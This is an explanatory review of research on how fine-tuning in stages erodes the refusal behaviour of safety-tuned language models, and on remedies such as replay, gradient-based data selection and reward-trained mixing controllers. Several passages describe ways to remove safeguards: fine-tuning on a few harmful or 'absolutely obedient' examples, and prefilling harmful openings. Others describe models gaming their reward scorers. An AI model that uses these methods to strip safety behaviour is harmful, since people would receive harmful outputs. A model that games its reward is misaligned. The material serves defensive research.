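# Preserving safety behaviour while a language model is fine-tuned in stages, and using safety validation signals as a reward

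## Fine-tuning a safety-trained model in stages

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as programming exercises with worked solutions. Most chat models have already been trained to refuse harmful requests before this happens. Later fine-tuning can weaken that behaviour, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. A developer who fine-tunes a model several times therefore has to check that it learns each new skill and keeps what it learned before. Some of the protections researchers have proposed only mix a few old examples into the new data. Others train a small program to decide how many to mix in, and reward it when safety measurements do not decline.

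### Instruction tuning and safety tuning

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with more questions about Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Instruction tuning teaches the model to do this by training it on instructions paired with good responses.

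Safety tuning teaches a model safety behaviour, which means refusing or safely handling harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Developers have the model imitate written examples, train it on human preferences between answers, or use reinforcement learning. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as prompts that are harmful or need careful handling, each paired with its intended response, often a refusal or a redirection.

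The part about harmless requests is easy to neglect, but nobody would use a model that refused every request, even though it would never help anyone do harm. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Lambert reproduces a 2023 exchange in which a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to kill all Python processes on a server. "Killing" a process means stopping a program, but the model declined to give advice on harming processes. Lambert attributes this partly to the settings under which Anthropic ran the model, and not to training alone.

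### Why developers update models in stages

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models can go on learning, gives two reasons why training once from the beginning on all the data, old and new, rarely works. Retraining a large model for every update costs too much, and new facts, events and usages keep arriving, so no single dataset is ever complete. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case about pre-training, the earliest and most expensive phase, where developers have usually started over whenever new data come in.

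A chat model goes through several stages of training even before its first release. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe that Lambert describes, starts with about a million instruction examples, moves on to about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and finishes with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. Fine-tuning after release adds more stages. Continual fine-tuning means training one model on a sequence of datasets, each of which is a stage.

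Laboratories that fine-tune their own safety-trained models are in the easiest position because they have the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the earlier data and the earlier tests. A company that adapts an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, often has no access to the data that made the model safe. According to Lambert, a substantial amount of fine-tuning for applications now starts from models that have already had extensive safety training. He thinks a base model is often the better starting point for anyone who wants to get rid of over-refusal. A company that starts from a base model must do the safety tuning itself.

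Some providers fine-tune models on datasets their customers upload, then host the resulting models. Alssum and colleagues point out that the provider is responsible for what the finished model produces but doesn't control the uploaded data, which may include harmful examples. The provider does control the safety tuning and the fine-tuning procedure.

### A sequence of four stages

*Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (Shihab, Afrin and Sharma, 2026) trains models on several such sequences. A useful running example is the one that goes from safety to code, then creative writing, then mathematics. The safety stage uses harmful and harmless prompts, and each later stage uses material from its own subject, such as programming tasks for code. Because safety comes first and its dataset is small, the model has to retain what it learned from a few examples through three later rounds of training on unrelated material.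 A company that downloads a safety-tuned model and teaches it to program is in a similar situation, but starts at the second stage.

At the end, the developer wants a model that can do the mathematics it has just learned, can still write code and stories, and still handles harmful and harmless requests as it did after the first stage. Achieving all three in the same model is difficult, although it is easy to achieve one at the expense of the others. For example, stopping after the safety stage would preserve the safety behaviour perfectly, but the model would learn no new skills.

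### Losses, gradient steps and adapters

The training loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts the responses in its training data. For $N$ instruction–response pairs, Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta),$$

where $x_i$ is an instruction, $y_i$ the response the model should give, and $\theta$ the model's weights. If the right response were a single token and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss on that example would be 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11.

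In each gradient step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on them, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With the batch size of 32 that Shihab and colleagues use, one pass through 3,200 coding examples takes 100 steps.

The validation loss is the same calculation on examples the developer keeps out of training. Suppose that during the code stage the training loss on code falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while the validation loss on a set of refusals rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The model is getting better at code and less likely to produce the refusals it once learned. The developer can detect the change in refusals only by computing the validation loss on them, because the code data wouldn't reveal it.

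Alssum and colleagues put the problem in these terms for the simplest case of two stages. Let $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ be the weights after safety tuning and $\theta^*$ the weights after training on the user's data. The aim is a low loss on the user's data with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}}).$$

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the user's data, so the safety loss can rise or fall as a side effect. A low safety loss is also only a proxy for what the developer cares about, which is how the model responds to new harmful prompts. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to certain written refusals.

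Many developers train a LoRA adapter instead of adjusting all the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices. The model computes with $W_0 + BA$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64 (the width of the thin matrices, and the setting in the ProxyMix experiments of Shihab and colleagues) holds about half a million, roughly 3 per cent as many. The savings can be far larger. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each new task requires from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

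The model's behaviour can change even though $W_0$ stays fixed, because its answers come from the sum of $W_0$ and the adapter. Removing the adapter restores the earlier model, including its safety behaviour, but also removes the new skill.

### Forgetting and replay

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, on five different task sequences without protection against forgetting. Scores measured right after the model trained on each task averaged 72.4. By the end of the sequences, the average over the same tasks had fallen to 48.9. Testing only the newest task at each stage would have missed this drop.

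Standard training tools do not necessarily protect against forgetting. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the training codebases nanoGPT and nanochat let a user load a saved model and continue training it on new text, but neither includes a technique against forgetting.

The most direct remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes examples from earlier stages into the training data of the current one. In the code stage, a batch of 32 might contain 24 programming tasks and 8 examples from the safety stage, a replay share of 25 per cent. Abbes and colleagues tested replay on models of the Llama family, with 100 billion tokens of training data in each of several languages, and found that it made learning more stable and prevented forgetting. They tested it on raw text, not on instructions or refusals, so the result supports replay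 as a general tool more than as a safety measure.

Replay also has drawbacks. The developer must keep the old data, which takes storage and can raise privacy problems, as Chen and colleagues note. At a fixed batch size, every replayed example also replaces a new one. The best amount to replay, and the best stage to replay from, may differ between the first hundred steps of the writing stage and the last hundred. A replay controller is a small policy that makes these choices at intervals during training by setting the share of each batch that comes from each dataset.

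### Two things a reward can train

"Policy" here is a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and a reward is a number that measures how well things went. Lambert explains both with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts out switching at random and over many attempts settles on a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on when the room is cold.

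Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is a widely used method for improving a policy in this way. The program runs the current policy for a while and records its actions and the rewards that follow. It then goes over these records several times, making actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so. It gives no credit for moving an action's probability more than a set fraction, say 20 per cent, from its value during the recording. The program then discards the records and collects new ones with the updated policy.

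The limit on each update matters. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the 20 per cent limit and −0.39 without a limit, though a single task made the second average negative.

A reward of this kind can train the language model itself. The model is then the policy, a prompt is the situation, and a complete answer is the action. For example, someone asks how to get into a locked car, the model answers, a scoring system rates the answer, and PPO changes the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The scoring system is usually another trained model and has weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that the policy may exploit them, finding answers that score well without being good.

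For this reason, developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward more as the model's answers drift further from those of a reference model, typically the model as it was before this training began. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain prompt 95 per cent of the time. If the new model refuses it 90 per cent of the time, the KL divergence (counting only "refuses" and "does not refuse") is about 0.02; if it refuses half the time, the divergence is about 0.83. A coefficient sets how much the divergence reduces the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that coefficients of 0 and 2 both led to poor human ratings and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Those figures depend on the scale of the reward, so other projects can't use them to choose a coefficient.

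A reward can also train the replay controller. Shihab and colleagues use a small neural network that receives recent validation losses every 50 gradient steps and returns a share for each dataset available so far. Halfway through the writing stage, it might assign 70 per cent to writing, 10 per cent to code and 20 per cent to safety, with nothing for mathematics because that stage has not begun. The language model then trains on this mixture by ordinary supervised training of its LoRA adapter. The reward reflects progress on the current stage, losses on the earlier ones and, where safety measurements exist, a safety score that counts correct refusals and subtracts for over-refusal. PPO uses this reward to update the controller's weights but not the language model's, so the reward affects the language model only through the choice of training data.

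"Trained with a safety reward" can describe either arrangement, but the risks differ. A language model that is rewarded for each answer can change its wording in many ways to raise its score. A controller in the four-stage sequence can choose at most four proportions, so it has far less room to exploit the safety measurement, although it can still favour a mixture that happens to suit the particular prompts used in that measurement.

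The controller learns slowly because it receives a reward only once every 50 gradient steps, whereas a language model can receive one for every answer it writes. Each complete attempt at its task also requires a run through all four stages. Shihab and colleagues therefore trained the controller on a much smaller language model before using it on the large one.

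## Why safety behaviour weakens under later instruction tuning

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on ordinary instruction data and found that both then answered harmful requests more often. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions and answers. They trained only Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a language model to answer questions about images.

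To measure safety, the researchers collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. Each model was fine-tuned for one pass over its new dataset.

| Model | New data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
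| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates for the same model differ a little because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation.

Malicious data did far more damage than Alpaca. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. But the damage from Alpaca is more likely to go unnoticed, because people who fine-tune on it, unlike those who train on harmful examples, have no particular reason to suspect that the model's refusals have weakened.

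Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened safety more consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but didn't test one against the other. They also found that safety fell further with higher learning rates and smaller batches, so the training settings explain part of the loss.

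### Newer models

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, give little reason to think that safety tuning holds up better in models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B in four stages: Dolly, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They then sent the models 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set and had another model, Llama Guard 3, judge the answers.

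The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully. Before any fine-tuning, it was 2.1 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 3.2 per cent for Llama. Averaged over the checkpoints (the saved versions of the model), it was 36.7 per cent for Qwen2.5, 44.2 per cent for Llama and 16.6 per cent for Qwen3. The rate also varied widely from stage to stage, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points for Llama. Bach and colleagues put Dolly first to reduce excessive refusal, so they intended some loosening. However, they didn't measure over-refusal, so their results can't show how much of the change was desirable.

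Larger models can lose safety behaviour too. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which other groups had made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning for mathematical reasoning. The original model gave harmful answers to 9.9 per cent of 1,000 harmful prompts, compared with 27.5 per cent for OpenThinker-32B and 50.3 per cent for s1.1-32B.

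Fine-tuning on harmless recordings can weaken safety behaviour in models that take speech and other sound as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that it raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12 per cent. The recordings were selected with a proximity filter, which keeps only examples close to some reference point, so the figure doesn't estimate the effect of an unselected dataset.

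### How a step on one task changes another loss

The safety loss and the task loss depend on the same weights. Let $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ be their gradients, lists of numbers that give, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step on the task with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{task}}$. To first order, the safety loss then becomes

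$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}.$$

The dot product at the end multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the step that improves the task also lowers the safety loss. If it is negative, the step raises the safety loss, which researchers call gradient conflict.

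Suppose a model has only two weights, a safety gradient of $(-1, 2)$ and a learning rate of 0.1. If one batch of coding exercises has the gradient $(3, 1)$, its dot product with the safety gradient is $-3 + 2 = -1$, so the step raises the safety loss by about 0.1. Another batch with the gradient $(1, 3)$ has a dot product of $-1 + 6 = 5$, so its step lowers the safety loss by about 0.5. Both steps lower their own task loss by about 1.0, so you can't tell from the task loss which one weakens safety. Gradient projection, one proposed remedy, removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient before the step.

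This formula is least informative right after safety tuning, when the safety loss may be near a minimum and its gradient close to zero. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, therefore use the next term of the approximation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \Delta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, \rho(H)\, \lVert \Delta \rVert^2.$$

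$\Delta$ is the total change in the weights during the later stage. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the safety loss curves in each direction, and $\rho(H)$ is the size of the sharpest curvature. Suppose the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Changing the first weight by 0.1 raises the safety loss by 0.05, while changing the second by the same amount raises it by 0.005.

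When the safety loss is at a minimum, further training on the task can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Once the weights have moved away from that minimum, the safety gradient is no longer zero, and its dot product with the task gradient again affects whether a training step raises or lowers the safety loss.

The same arithmetic would apply to any two skills, so it does not explain why training on mathematics or recipes should weaken refusals in particular. Researchers have proposed two more specific reasons, which concern where in an answer safety tuning has its effect and how little data it uses compared with pre-training.

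### The first few words of a refusal

A model's refusals tend to start with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 per cent of their harmful prompts. Google's Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" on 96.7 per cent.

Forcing the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had no safety tuning, to start each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut Llama's harmfulness rate from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent and Gemma's from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that harmful instructions rarely follow those words. Safety tuning can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the probability of its opening words.

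Qi and colleagues tested whether real safety tuning takes this shortcut by comparing safety-tuned models with their base versions, token by token, on pre-written harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, so a safety-tuned model that has begun a harmful answer continues it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as the opening grew longer.

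The way developers collect safety data makes this outcome likely. People who write example answers don't normally start explaining how to build a bomb and then stop, so imitating them doesn't teach the model to stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it rarely receives a penalty for continuing one.

Fine-tuning might quickly undo a safeguard that depends on a few tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two gradient steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The first tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and the model's probabilities changed most at those positions.

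That experiment used harmful data, so the explanation for ordinary data extrapolates from it. A dataset of recipes and Python functions contains answers that begin with the content the user asked for, and training on them could make such openings more likely after harmful prompts too. An attack in the 2023 paper falls between these cases. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten conversations with no harmful content, in which the model called itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and began its answers by agreeing to do what the user asked. The model's harmfulness rate rose from 0 to 87.3 per cent. We can't attribute the whole effect to the first few tokens, because the examples changed the model's description of itself as well as its openings.

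"Shallow" here describes what the model writes, and the model may still register harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers, then examined the models' internal states. At those tokens, the states separated harmful from harmless content more clearly the further the answer had gone. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens.

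Safety tuning doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with a version that presents the training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the average suppression of unsafe tokens was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of an answer. The suppression measurement doesn't settle whether they would also resist later fine-tuning.

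### Reversion towards pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that safety tuning is fragile because it uses far less text than pre-training. They argue that further fine-tuning makes a model revert towards its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts the next token, the fewer bits it needs to encode a text, so lowering the training loss amounts to improving compression. Suppose one model compresses a very large dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$ (pre-training), a much smaller one $\mathcal{D}_2$ (safety tuning) and a still smaller addition $\mathcal{D}_3$ (later fine-tuning). As $\mathcal{D}_3$ grows, compression of both older datasets gets worse. According to the theorem, it worsens faster for the safety-tuning data than for the pre-training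 data, by a factor on the order of $|\mathcal{D}_1| / |\mathcal{D}_2|$.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches the weaker spring further, and the stiffness of each spring corresponds to the size of a dataset:

$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\, \Delta D_1 \approx |\mathcal{D}_2|\, \Delta D_2,$$

where $\Delta D_i$ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and dataset $i$. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a shift of 0.0001 away from the first goes with a shift of about 1 away from the second.

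The theorem's assumptions limit where it applies. It assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, whereas in continual fine-tuning the earlier ones are usually absent by the time the last one arrives. It also assumes that the data within the datasets follow Pareto distributions, in which a few items are very common and most are rare, and that the new data vary only in quantity.

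In experiments closer to practice, Ji and colleagues report that performance falls quickly at first, then more slowly once the model is near its pretrained behaviour. The effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. If that holds generally, results from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could understate the problem in the largest models.

Bach and colleagues also summarise a finding called rebound, in which models that had trained on more examples of good behaviour started out better but deteriorated faster when they then trained on bad examples. More safety tuning of the same kind might therefore give less protection than it seems to. However, these tests used data chosen to reverse the earlier training, and training on a set of medical questions may not have the same effect.

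### Which examples do the damage

Bach and colleagues used Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples, to test whether the damage depends only on the quantity of new data. If it does, any 3,000 examples from the dataset should do about the same damage. For each example, they calculated the length of the gradient (the gradient norm), which measures how strongly that single example pushes on the weights of the original, safety-tuned model. They then trained separate copies of the model, with the same settings, on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradient norms, the 3,000 closest to the median and 3,000 chosen at random.

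After fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1 to 18.4 per cent. It rose to 12.7 per cent with random examples and 5.8 per cent with moderate-gradient examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 3.2 per cent to 15.1, 9.8 and 4.9 per cent respectively. Bach and colleagues also tested how well the fine-tuned models' safety behaviour withstood shifts to their weights in 100 random directions. Qwen2.5's robustness score fell from 78.5 to 48.8 with the largest-gradient examples and to 65.5 with the moderate-gradient ones.

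The damaging examples were ordinary questions with short answers. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the high-gradient group, 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the low-gradient group. Many of the high-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions about a given passage. If asked whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, a chat model would normally write a sentence or two, but the answer in the dataset might be only "Fruit". The model gives that short answer a low probability, so the loss is high and the gradient is large. Bach and colleagues conclude that the problem is mismatched format and has little to do with the subject of the question.

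The paper presents these results as evidence for elasticity, and they do support it, though only weakly. Qwen2.5 ended up closer to its pretrained version after training on the high-gradient examples than after training on the middling ones (a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18), and further from its safety-tuned version (0.25 against 0.17). Llama showed the same pattern.

Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction from the safety-tuned weights back to the pretrained ones. Larger gradients pointed that way slightly more often in parts of the final layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, but the middle layers showed no such relation. They call this result preliminary, which is fair because the correlation appeared in a different part of the final layer in each of the two models. They also label the Qwen model as 7B in one place and 1.5B in another.

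The proposed remedy is to leave out the damaging examples. The program first drops examples whose loss is unusually low or high, keeping about 68 per cent of each batch. It then computes gradient norms for the remaining examples and trains on those closest to the median norm, which make up a fifth of the original batch. The procedure needs no safety data but increases computation by 51 per cent. Average attack success rates over the four-stage sequence were as follows:

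| Training data in each batch | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| The fifth nearest the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| The fifth with the smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Some of the safety gain comes simply from training on less data, as the results for the random fifth show, and for Llama this gain is quite large. Selecting examples by gradient does considerably better than selecting them at random. The models also learned their tasks about as well from the fifth with mid-sized gradients as from all the data. Average task scores were 60.9 with that fifth against 59.1 with all the data for Qwen2.5, 46.4 against 46.5 for Llama, and 58.1 against 54.2 for Qwen3. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but lowered task performance by 0.8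 to 1.9 points compared with choosing the mid-sized ones. On HarmBench, a second and more varied test, Llama's attack success rate was 5.0 per cent with the mid-sized fifth and 27.8 per cent with all the data.

Of the other methods tested, O-LoRA came closest, at 16.5, 23.3 and 6.8 per cent. It keeps the adapter for each new stage in directions that earlier stages didn't use.

It is less clear that the gradient calculation causes the reduction in attack success. Bach and colleagues also varied the share of each batch that they kept, using Qwen3. The attack success rate was 6.6 per cent when they kept 60 per cent of each batch, and 6.0 per cent when they kept 20. But the first filter, which uses only the loss, had already cut the batch to about 68 per cent, so the gradients had little effect on which examples were kept in the 60 per cent run. Its attack success rate was still far below the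 16.6 per cent from training on all the data. Dropping examples with extreme losses may therefore achieve most of the benefit with much less computation, which a run with the loss filter alone would test.

### Whether safety is forgotten more than other skills

General catastrophic forgetting would affect safety along with every other skill, so the loss of safety would need no special explanation. Ung and colleagues looked for a difference between safety and other skills by training in both orders. They paired three safety tasks with three tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each of the nine pairs, they trained one copy of the base Llama 2 7B model on the safety task first and another on it second. Every dataset had 2,261 examples and every stage lasted 100 steps.

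In all nine pairs, the safety task lost more from being trained first than the other task did. The average loss was 17.9 points for the safety tasks and 3.8 for the others. The largest loss was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the score fell by 46.9 points after training on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. In the reverse order, the CommonsenseQA score fell by 16.9 points.

Part of this gap arises because the model had less accuracy to lose on CommonsenseQA 2.0. Its questions are yes-or-no, so guessing gives 50 per cent, and the model started at only about 61 per cent. It lost 9.3 of those 11 points above chance after training on ToxiGen, a task of labelling statements as toxic or not. ToxiGen also has two possible answers, but the model started at 91 per cent, and when the training order was reversed it lost 38 of its 41 points above chance. The two losses are proportionally similar.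 Limited room to fall doesn't explain the result on ARC, a set of school science questions with four options, where the model scored about 77 per cent and lost at most about one point after any of the safety tasks.

None of the three safety tasks tests refusal. The third, SaFeRDialogues, trains the model to respond gracefully when someone points out that it has said something offensive. It is the only one of the three with free-form answers, and scores on it fell by only 0.8 to 4.4 points. The difference between ARC and BBQ may therefore have less to do with safety than with how each task relates to what the model had already learned. Pre-training covers plenty of school science, but a fixed way of answering questions about stereotypes is probably newer to the model.

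Ung and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the curvature of the loss. Training on BBQ and ToxiGen ended in sharper minima than training on the other four tasks, and curvature accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in average forgetting across all six. Six data points are few for such a claim, but the second-order formula does predict this relation.

Forgetting was again uneven across groups. After training on ToxiGen and then CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy on statements about Muslims fell about ten points further than the average for all groups. But retraining on 5 per cent of the safety data, about 113 examples, nearly restored the earlier safety performance and only slightly reduced performance on the other task. So few examples would probably not have been enough if the weights had retained nothing from the original safety training.

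### Training with verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is one that a program can check, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. With such a reward, the model learns from its own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate answers from other sources.

Cho and colleagues compared supervised training with training on verifiable rewards by testing models before and after training on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. Six models were trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics or code. The supervised models were OpenThinker and s1.1. The share of harmful answers rose by an average of 24.8 percentage points after supervised training and fell by an average of 3.2 points after training with verifiable rewards.

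That average makes the reward-trained group look better than it should, because three of its six models started from base or mathematics versions that already gave many harmful answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 62.6 per cent of the largest collection harmfully before training, and 52.6 or 38.0 per cent afterwards, depending on the algorithm. The other three started from instruction-tuned models, the relevant starting point for anyone trying to preserve safety behaviour. Their harmful-answer rates on the same collection rose from 14.3 to 14.9 per cent, from 14.3 to 17.1 and from 9.9 to 15.7. The first increase is negligible, but the last is too large to attribute to chance.

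The closest thing to a direct comparison is between the models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The figures are the shares of answers that the HarmBench classifier labelled harmful.

| Collection (number of prompts) | Starting model | Verifiable rewards | OpenThinker | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (1,000) | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
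| Controversial topics (40) | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Physical safety (100) | 16% | 14% | 35% | 29% |
| Harmful questions (100) | 10% | 12% | 33% | 45% |

The reward-trained model clearly did better overall. But different groups trained these models on different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. The supervised models had learned to imitate reasoning written elsewhere, and may have copied patterns particular to it.

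Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They describe an answer as following one of several paths $r$, each with some chance $g_x(r)$ of success on prompt $x$. The ideal result of training with a verifiable reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$p^\star(r \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g_x(r)/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Successful paths become more common, and nothing else changes. If successful and unsuccessful paths are equally likely to be safe, the share of safe answers stays the same.

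For example, suppose half the paths succeed and $\beta$ is 1, so that training multiplies the weight of successful paths by about 2.7. If 90 per cent of both successful and unsuccessful paths are safe, 90 per cent of answers will still be safe after training. If 80 per cent of the successful paths and all the unsuccessful ones are safe, the share of safe answers drops from 90 to about 85 per cent.

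The proof's main weakness is its assumption that success and safety are independent. Cho and colleagues give an upper limit on how much the safe share can change when they aren't, but it can be too loose to help. With a very weak KL penalty, such as the $\beta$ of 0.0001 they use for the 7B model, nearly all the probability moves to successful paths. If half the paths succeeded at the start, the limit allows the safe share to change by up to 100 percentage points.

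The proof also describes an ideal policy, one prompt at a time. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that helps with algebra can change its response to a request for malware. The dot product measures this possibility, but the proof does not account for it.

### Telling the explanations apart

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists further possible explanations. Safety behaviour may depend on a small number of weights, or the damage may depend on how similar the new data are to the safety data, or on particular features of their content. Several explanations could be true at once. For example, the one-word answer "Fruit" fits all three of the main ones. Its first token has a high loss, so training on it produces a large gradient, shifts the probabilities at the start of answers, and may move the model towards its pretrained version.

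The first-token and elasticity explanations predict different results when the training is changed. If the first tokens of an answer carry most of the safety behaviour, then holding their probabilities steady during fine-tuning should preserve most of it. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2024 and found that safety lasted better under fine-tuning attacks. This somewhat favours the first-token explanation, because elasticity gives no special role to the start of an answer. A stricter test would fine-tune on ordinary data and compare this constraint with an equally strong one on later tokens.

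The two accounts also predict different effects from additional safety tuning. Under the elasticity account, rebound implies that a model with more safety tuning should lose its safety behaviour faster at first. Under the first-token account, the effect depends on whether the training reaches further into the answer. An experiment could give two models equal amounts of safety data, include answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals in only one of the sets, and fine-tune both models on the same code. Elasticity in its simple form predicts little difference between them, while the first-token account predicts that the model trained on those answers would keep more of its safety behaviour.

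The most useful experiment on gradient conflict would separate a gradient's direction from its length. Bach and colleagues' groups differ in both, and in the format of the answers. They tried gradient clipping, which shortens a batch's gradient when it is too long, but it lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 36.7 to 31.2 per cent. However, their optimiser, AdamW, rescales its steps anyway, so clipping may not have shortened them much. Rewriting the one-word answers as full sentences with the same content would be more informative, because if the damage disappeared, the format would be responsible.

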